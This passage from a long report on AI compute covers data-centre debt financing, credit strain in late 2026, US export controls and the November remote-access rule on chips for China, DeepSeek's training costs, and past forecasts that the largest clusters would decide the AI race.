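Meta used a third arrangement for Hyperion, selling 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%, a rate that Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street* compares with the 5.5% yield on Meta's own bonds. Meta can leave every four years, but if it does and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that keeping the debt off its books will cost Meta more than $5 billion in extra interest.

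Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Within two months, lenders had become much more nervous.

### The credit strain of late 2026

The AI industry had raised $300 billion of investment-grade debt by late October, about three times as much as in all of 2025. The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry* cites Bloomberg for that figure and Morgan Stanley for data on credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. In September, investors bought more than $9 billion of these swaps a week on the debt of seven large companies tied to AI, up from $2 billion a week in July.

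The cost of insuring SpaceX's debt reached a record 266 basis points on Friday 23 October, according to *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo*, a syndicated report published by NDTV Profit. At that price, insuring $100 million of debt costs $2.66 million a year. The three largest rating agencies all rated SpaceX investment grade, but the price was more typical of a junk-rated company.

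Musk claimed that weekend that lenders had almost completely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, the specialist companies that rent out AI chips. SpaceX competes with them, so he had an interest in making these claims. Morgan Stanley's analysts made a similar but milder point, that higher borrowing costs were dividing the industry by credit quality. They thought Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could withstand the higher costs.

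Later deals fit the analysts' account better than Musk's. On 20 November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to finance SpaceX's chips, and CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports that they increased the amount because of strong demand. On 1 December, the 9.75% bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yielded 16.57%, which implies a price of roughly 80 cents on the dollar. At about the same time, CNBC's source said that a $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan backed by chips and a contract with Meta was heavily oversubscribed. Investors were still willing to lend against Meta's promise to pay, even through a company whose own bonds they distrusted.

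Separate loans can also depend on the same customer. Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su studied this in a November working paper, which Market Business News summarises. In their model of a severe downturn, private losses were about 30% lower when missed payments did not spread between key companies. The model does not estimate how likely such a downturn is, and they found substantial equity cushions on existing debts. But Anthropic now supports the TPU debt, the five building loans and about a third of SpaceX's revenue. If its sales fell sharply, all of those lenders would have a problem at once.

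### Newcomers and the companies already inside

The cost of a gigawatt site is a high barrier for newcomers. It is about 190 times what Z.ai spent on research and development compute in a year, and even if Z.ai could spread it over five years, each year's share would be nearly 40 times that spending. Z.ai can still train good models, but it could not build a site like this without a guarantor. Broadcom and Google had reasons to back Anthropic that don't apply to a small company, since Anthropic was already a leading developer and would buy enormous amounts of their equipment. If credit gets tighter, lenders will probably ask for even stronger guarantors.

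xAI shows that a newcomer can get in with enough money. It was a young company when it built Colossus 1, and it relied on a founder who could raise billions. But getting in didn't put it ahead, since its chips now help Anthropic and Google.

Big sites give a company a much smaller advantage over rivals that also have them. Five different companies own the five largest sites, and the largest has only about 1.9 times as much compute as the fifth largest. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a lag of about three months for that gap. This assumes that each site serves only one developer, which isn't true of Colossus 2 or Fairwater Atlanta. The largest planned sites also belong to several companies. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin should be the biggest in 2028, at 2,263 megawatts, followed by New Carlisle at 1,925 and a Stargate site in New Mexico at 1,750.

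OpenAI and Anthropic have reached gigawatt scale while owning little of the infrastructure they use. Outside forecasts put each of them at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At $41 billion a gigawatt, each would be using more than $200 billion worth of equipment and buildings, nearly all of it paid for by others.

### The compute that frontier laboratories don't use

Most of the world's AI compute is still used outside the frontier laboratories. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that installing a chip takes three to six months, which would mean that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of that running compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%.

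Epoch AI therefore thinks the five used less than half. Its later estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so their share depends somewhat on how long installation takes. The rest of the world's AI compute probably goes to recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller language model developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

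A newcomer could in principle rent computing power, but the leaders are taking a larger share of it. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI gives an example in which two laboratories together have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. A newcomer would then be competing with them for nearly every new chip.

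The leaders could also no longer grow much faster than the world's total supply. To keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Slower growth would also lengthen existing leads. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be nearly 13 months behind instead of ten.

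## Chip access under export controls

Most developers can get as many chips as they can pay for, at least if they are willing to wait. Chinese developers can't, because US export controls have limited which AI chips companies may sell them since October 2022. The controls are therefore the closest thing to an experiment on whether compute or ideas matter more. Chinese laboratories read the same papers as American ones, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But 80,000 Hours also estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

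The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, which is between the lags that compute alone and ideas alone would predict. Based on compute alone, a 16-fold gap should produce a lag of about a year. The lag formula gives 12 months when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated 13 months. If ideas alone decided who was ahead, the lag should be only as long as it takes to learn a method and train a model with it, which took rivals about two to five months for reasoning models.

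IFP thinks distillation accounts for the missing half of the predicted lag. That is plausible, but the calculation can't distinguish distillation from anything else that helps a follower, such as published methods or better engineering. Export controls are also a messy experiment, because chips bought before a rule keep working after it takes effect and many restricted chips have reached China anyway.

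### From October 2022 to the rental rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its rule of 7 October 2022 restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

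In October 2023 BIS stopped considering the speed of the links between chips and added a limit on performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same computing power. The new rule also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, partly to slow China's own chipmakers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

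Nvidia had designed another weaker chip for China, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department required a licence for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to China if the US government received 25%, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case, as the law firm Pillsbury describes. China has in effect blocked the H200 too, to push its companies towards domestic chips, so some of the shortage is Beijing's choice.

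Chinese companies could still rent AI chips located abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether this covered chips that stayed abroad and ran computations for a Chinese client. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* reports, but it did not ban remote access.

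The US government may have had reasons to let Chinese companies rent chips through the cloud. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that renting let Washington see what those companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and preserved leverage for later. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close this gap. BIS acted in November, before the bill had become law.

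### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such clients later also needs a licence.

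Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

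12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also puts the threshold at about 760 H100s and calls this a very small cluster. Still, 760 H100s running continuously could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or several that work together over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Under this wording, a Chinese client might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be enough for many experiments but not for a very large training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly.

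BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, because it thinks they don't pose the same security threat. Data centres that were already serving Chinese clients have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those without one must stop or "face future export restrictions." Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the agency named no factors for deciding them.

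The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia because the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but that may not be easy. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, so BIS has little power over it.

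BIS's authority over renting computing capacity abroad is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the agency used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now claims that the 2023 wording banned the practice all along.

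Enforcement is also uncertain. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that Commerce was not its main supporter. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce it. In its December research note *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects an outcome between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing.

Businesses have already reacted to this uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, and that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

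### DeepSeek's budget and its chips

Both sides of the argument over export controls cite DeepSeek as evidence. In a December 2024 technical report, the company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The run used 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days with every chip running continuously. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure became famous after the company released R1 the next month, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

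DeepSeek said in its report that the $5.6 million covered only the final run, not earlier research or tests of designs, algorithms and data. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent between $3.40 and $9.40 on other research and development compute for every dollar they spent on final runs. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, it would have spent another $19 million to $52 million on compute for V3. Reinforcement learning added little to the cost. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s.

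The figure also leaves out the cost of owning chips. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he said he couldn't be certain. If the reports were right, the cluster that trained V3 contained about 4% of DeepSeek's chips.

DeepSeek did a lot with limited hardware, even if the $5.6 million cost figure exaggerated how much. Its engineers wrote their own code to work around the H800's slow links and trained partly with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. They came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using roughly a tenth of the training compute by Epoch AI's very rough estimates.

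But DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could have bought legally before October 2023, so V3 is better evidence about the weak first version of the controls than about the later ones. DeepSeek has since fallen further behind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used about 2.8 times as much training compute as R1. It would have used 7.5 times as much if DeepSeek's compute had grown fivefold a year, the field's usual rate. R1 was three points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index at release, and V4-Pro was 12.5 points behind, a gap of nearly 11 months at the recent rate of progress.

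This is what one would expect from a company that had run short of chips, but it is only one company, and other Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier.

DeepSeek is reportedly training its next generation of flagship models, after V4, on Huawei chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that an earlier attempt to train on Huawei chips had failed and that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia. A strong model trained entirely on Huawei chips would therefore be new evidence of what those chips can do, but nobody outside the company can yet say how the training is going.

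### Where Chinese compute came from

Before the November rule, Chinese developers could use legally imported chips, chips made in China, smuggled chips and rented chips. The Hindustan Times reports IFP's estimate that remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggling a fifth.

Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) compared rented chips with the compute China owns. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 alone.

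| Source | Period | Route | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 2026 | Renting | Nearly a quarter of China's compute |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | Renting | About a fifth of all compute, a third of what can train the best models |
| King | May 2026 | Renting | Could add over 60% to China's own compute |
| IFP | 2026 | Smuggling | A fifth of China's compute |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute |
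| CNAS | 2024 | Smuggling | About 140,000 chips, 10% of training compute |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

King's 60% would make rented chips about 38% of the total (0.6 ÷ 1.6). ChinaTalk's April estimate was similar, at more than a third. Its later, lower estimate came from a new model of Chinese compute, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies rented less.

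Epoch AI's smuggling estimate combines two calculations. One starts with court cases and news investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for most of these. Epoch AI discounted the allegations that might be false and assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could have been a minor source of chips or the largest one.

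Trade statistics offer an independent check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches are common because countries often record origins and destinations differently, and the category includes ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues also looked at prices. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which they think only AI hardware could explain. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to identify another route, purchases by universities.

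There is some evidence that the best Chinese models depend on rented or smuggled chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H100, in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have obtained Blackwell chips by renting or smuggling them.

No figure for China's total compute is very reliable. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an earlier ChinaTalk estimate, claimed to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

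### How much the rule could delay China

IFP expected China's compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s now to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian article on the study. Within that total, rented compute was to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. As a rough estimate, if the rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million in 2027, which is 30% more than it has now but almost a third less than IFP expected.

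The loss is a factor of 8.8 ÷ 6, or about 1.47. The lag formula gives a delay of ln(1.47) / ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which everything else improves each year.

| What grows | Yearly growth (g) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| China's compute alone, at IFP's forecast rate | 1.9× | 7 months |
| The same, with methods improving threefold | 5.7× | 2.6 months |
| Effective compute at the rate of the leading developers | 15× | 1.7 months |

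ChinaTalk's six-month figure, which measures compute lead, is close to the top row. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would be shorter, perhaps two or three months, because better methods would make up for some of the missing compute. It could be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed work on those methods.

These are national averages, and some developers rent far more than others. A start-up that rented three-quarters of its chips would be left with a quarter of its compute if it lost access to them, and would need six months to recover even at 15-fold growth.

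### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts in November that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and that updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. The Hindustan Times reports both statements. Wu also said Alibaba was training its next generation of Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

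These statements are fairly good evidence that the rule hurts, since executives don't usually tell investors about delays unless they have to. They are weaker evidence about how far China will fall behind. Both companies could blame the rule for problems they already had, and Alibaba has a reason to promote its own chips.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are better placed than most, because they are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and will get the best Chinese ones first. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no other business to support them and need new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar told the Hindustan Times that for them "stalling out is an existential risk." Companies that only build applications on top of existing models should hardly be affected, an education technology founder told The Straits Times.

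### The argument for controls

Amodei made the best-known case for export controls in a January 2025 essay, a few days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. He argued that DeepSeek's V3 was about what one should expect from falling training costs, and that it roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. He also argued that developers spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, so efficient methods make chips more valuable.

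Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both China and the United States would have such systems. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a while. He thought that even a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems could help build better ones.

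His argument depends on controls being able to keep China below the necessary number of chips. By IFP's figures, China already has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so its total is already in the "millions". But those chips are spread across many companies, which use some of them for purposes other than developing models. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Whether controls have worked therefore depends on how many chips the largest Chinese laboratory can gather, which public estimates of China's total don't show.

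Anthropic has since argued for controls again in scenarios for 2028, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Chinese laboratories sell cheap alternatives to Claude, or give them away, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of copying from it. Anthropic also rents huge numbers of chips in a tight market, which would be easier if fewer Chinese companies were bidding for them. These interests don't make its argument wrong, but Anthropic would probably favour controls even if they did little for national security.

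Other supporters don't share that interest. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He notes that a Huawei chip launched this year is behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If he is right, China can't replace the chips it loses any time soon.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. His statement gives some support to the case for export controls.

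### The arguments against

One objection to export controls is that China already has enough chips to develop new algorithms. Barnett found that about half of 36 published innovations needed no more than eight H100s, and the rental threshold alone allows 95 times that many. DeepSeek developed its most influential methods with far less compute than its American rivals. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House committee that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficient models and wide adoption, partly because they lack compute. On this view, controls push Chinese researchers towards ideas that make chips matter less.

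A laboratory with few chips may be able to invent a method but not make full use of it. Some methods help only in large runs, and checking that a method works at full scale can take more compute than finding it. A laboratory with 760 chips might discover something valuable and publish it, as Chinese laboratories usually do, and an American company with a million chips might then benefit more from it.

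Another objection is that scarcity speeds up the growth of China's own chip industry. Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told AFP in a story published by The Straits Times that the restrictions could accelerate the move to domestic chips. He said the move would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together. UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

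China could meet that forecast without having more chips. Suppose domestic companies supply 40 processors and foreign companies supply 60. If the foreign supply falls to five and domestic output doesn't change, the domestic share rises to 40 ÷ 45, or 89%, while the total falls by more than half. A growing domestic share is good for Huawei, but it doesn't help Chinese developers catch up unless output also grows.

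Chinese chip output is hard to raise. The memory maker CXMT has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can't produce the most advanced chips and is expanding slowly. Both depend on foreign tools, which American controls also restrict. Still, more demand from Tencent and Alibaba gives Chinese suppliers money and experience they wouldn't have if those companies could still buy from Nvidia.

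Some opponents of the controls also think selling to China is good for the United States. BIS made this argument in January, when its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." Blocking sales gives up the income from them and the visibility into Chinese activity that the Carnegie Endowment described.

### Results that would favour each side

If compute matters most, the lag of Chinese models, about six and a half months, should grow during 2027, especially on long and difficult tasks, where scores don't reach a ceiling. Start-ups that relied on rented chips should fall behind Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which have their own stocks. Fewer releases from MiniMax or Moonshot would also suggest that compute matters most.

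If ideas matter most, the lag should stay at about six months even if estimates of Chinese training compute stop growing or fall. Especially strong evidence would be a DeepSeek model that was trained only on Huawei chips and came within a few months of the best American model. So would a new Chinese method that American laboratories adopted and that worked just as well for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips.

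The claim that scarcity is speeding up the domestic chip industry needs a separate measure. If it is true, CXMT's share of usable memory and Huawei's total output should rise faster than was forecast before November 2026. One baseline is Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's 2026 production would be less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia shipped worldwide.

A short lag would be weak evidence about ideas if BIS granted most licences, if Chinese companies rented chips through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, as one consultant told the Hindustan Times they might, or if Beijing let in the H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. A longer lag wouldn't prove that compute was the cause, because American laboratories have been cracking down on distillation at the same time. Comparing Chinese developers with each other would help separate the two effects, since the crackdown affects all of them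 but the rental rule mostly affects those without their own chips.

The rule will also take time to affect Chinese models. Data centres can keep serving existing Chinese clients until 17 February, and developers usually release a model some months after they pay for most of its compute. Chinese models released before the summer of 2027 will mostly be built with chips that the laboratories had before the rule.

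## Forecasts that the largest clusters would decide the race

Since at least 2017, people have predicted that whoever had the most computing power would win the AI race, and several of those predictions are now old enough to check. Most make one or more of three claims. The compute claim is that work on the best models will need enormous amounts of compute. The narrowing claim is that only a few developers will be able to keep up. The runaway claim is that the largest spender will gain a permanent lead.

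Each claim can be true without the next. A very expensive field can still have a dozen rich competitors, and two or three survivors can keep overtaking each other for years. By early December 2026, the compute claim had held up very well, the narrowing claim had a mixed record, and no runaway forecast whose deadline had passed had come true.

### Two essays about scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known statement of the idea behind these forecasts in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He concluded from seven decades of AI research that general methods that can use more computation win in the end. He argued that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs because they treat the available computation as fixed, when its price falls so quickly that far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research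 project takes.

Sutton's essay is about which methods win and makes no forecast about which developer will. Falling compute prices help everyone who waits, so his argument supports the access effect as much as the performance effect.

Branwen (2020) set out *The scaling hypothesis* on 28 May 2020 in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just described. Branwen argued that neural networks generalise better and develop new abilities when they get more data and compute, and that GPT-3 had done so at a scale that was trivial by global standards. The strong version of the hypothesis is that intelligence needs only simple units, simple learning rules and enough varied experience, with no further great discovery. For some time afterwards, companies imitated GPT-3 without trying anything a hundred times larger, which Branwen took as a sign that few of them believed in scaling.

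GPT-4 and its successors bore out the weaker version, that larger networks would gain new abilities. The strong version, that no extra ideas would be needed, is harder to judge because OpenAI made its reasoning models by adding large-scale reinforcement learning to a language model. Someone who believes in scaling can call that more compute applied to a simple method, while a sceptic can call it an extra idea.

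### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2017 and 2018

OpenAI's founders discussed the same question in private. OpenAI released many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), published in December 2024 while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, so they may not represent the whole discussion.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, changed his mind about how much compute mattered. In February 2016 he wrote that researchers couldn't build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that massive clusters helped but mattered less than talented people. In June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

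He explained that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments side by side, but not one large experiment quickly, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of chips work on a single experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

A month later he added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He said researchers lose track of what they are testing when runs take longer, and simply use a bigger model when runs are shorter. He thought hardware therefore limited what they could discover, and that enough of it would lead them to the right algorithms, so an advantage in compute would eventually produce an advantage in methods too.

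He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI training) to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million. He also wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He expected annual hardware spending to grow exponentially, but thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability.

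OpenAI's spending did grow enormously, to about $14 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and 2025 together, by Epoch AI's estimates. That doesn't disprove the $10 billion figure, since hardware keeps getting cheaper and someone might still build AGI for less. The evidence against his timing is stronger. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might produce AGI, and that finding the algorithm would take two to four more years, which gives 2023 to 2025. By then, no company had a system that most people accepted as AGI. In the same email, he also expected the complete solution of robotics by 2020.

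Musk was more worried about Google. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure", and that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. In another email from about the same time, which OpenAI (2024) published in March 2024, he called Tesla the only company that could even hope to compete with Google. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, he put its chance of being relevant at zero without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He wrote that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately".

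Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times OpenAI's stock. If he was right, Google's lead was as large as feared. Yet by 2023 OpenAI had the better model. It had also put more compute into GPT-4 than Google put into PaLM 2, so compute probably helped decide that contest. Google had many more chips but didn't commit as many to one model.

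Musk was right that staying relevant would cost billions a year, but wrong that OpenAI needed the money immediately. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 appeared the next year. His warning about Google is harder to judge because it applied only if OpenAI did not change course. By March 2019 OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm, which he could say was the dramatic change he had asked for.

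### Two forecasts from 2023

In investor documents that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Anthropic planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on its next model, which would need around 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI had already used an estimated twice as many operations for GPT-4, which it released three weeks before TechCrunch's report.

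VentureBeat covered the same documents, which gave Anthropic's target of raising up to $5 billion in two years, and connected them to fears that a few companies would capture the industry. Start-ups were already struggling to rent chips from the big cloud companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, 13 times its earlier two-year target.

The documents used the plural "companies", so the forecast could still hold if two or three leaders kept changing places. Readers have also disagreed about whether "anyone" means only newcomers or includes OpenAI, which is the more natural reading in a pitch to investors. And the forecast is about the companies that train the best models, which may not be those with the largest clusters.

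The forecast's deadline hasn't arrived, because the next cycle starts with the models of 2027. Meta's recent progress is a weak early sign against it. Meta's best model was 22 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025 and about eight points behind at the end of July 2026. At the recent rate of improvement, those gaps equal 19 months and seven months of progress. But Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, so its progress is little evidence about whether a newcomer could do the same.

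Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a blunter forecast in New Delhi in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in India, asked how an Indian team might build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build on). Zee News quotes Altman as saying that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that they shouldn't try. In DailyAI's fuller version, he added that it was their job to try anyway and that he believed both.

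If Altman's 2023 remark applied to everyone, it was proved wrong in less than nine months, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. It still holds for small teams, none of which had produced a leading model by December 2026. DeepSeek came closest, but it reportedly had 50,000 chips. Altman later said that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. In February 2025, according to Storyboard18, he said he still thought it was expensive to stay at the front in pretrained models. That claim is only about compute and is much easier to defend than his 2023 remark.

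### The Google memo

The most famous contrary forecast came from inside Google, the company Musk had expected to win. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked document on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer who had posted it on an internal system in early April, where colleagues shared it thousands of times. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI could win the race, and that open-source models would eventually surpass OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance.

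Sernau's main evidence was LoRA, a method that makes it cheap to adapt an existing model. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Changing a 10,000 by 10,000 grid directly means adjusting 100 million numbers. LoRA instead learns two thin grids that multiply to give the change, for example 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, so it adjusts only 160,000 numbers. Amateurs used it on Meta's leaked LLaMA model and others that followed, often for about $100. Sernau argued that because people could stack such changes, quick work on small models would beat slow work on large ones in the long run.

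The $100 didn't include the cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. His tests were also lenient. In one, people preferred the open model Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. A model that won 20% of comparisons, tied 31% and lost 49% would pass this test despite losing more than twice as often as it won. In another, the model Open Assistant received 48.3% of preferences to ChatGPT's 51.7%. Ordinary questions like these, much like a saturated benchmark, do little to distinguish strong models.

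Three and a half years later, open models have not eclipsed the best closed ones and still trail them by several months. Sernau was also wrong about the long-run value of large models, and his view that Meta was "the one clear winner" looked poor after Llama 4 in 2025. But he was right that neither Google nor OpenAI would win outright. The lead on Epoch AI's index has passed between laboratories 12 times since GPT-4 came out.

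Critics of AI companies' valuations still use the memo's title. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, agrees with them that individual models soon lose their value, because the price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. But he argues that laboratories can still earn a great deal by staying ahead. Sernau's memo doesn't treat models and laboratories separately. A laboratory can lose every individual lead within weeks and still stay among the leaders for years, as OpenAI has.

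### Forecasts with numbers

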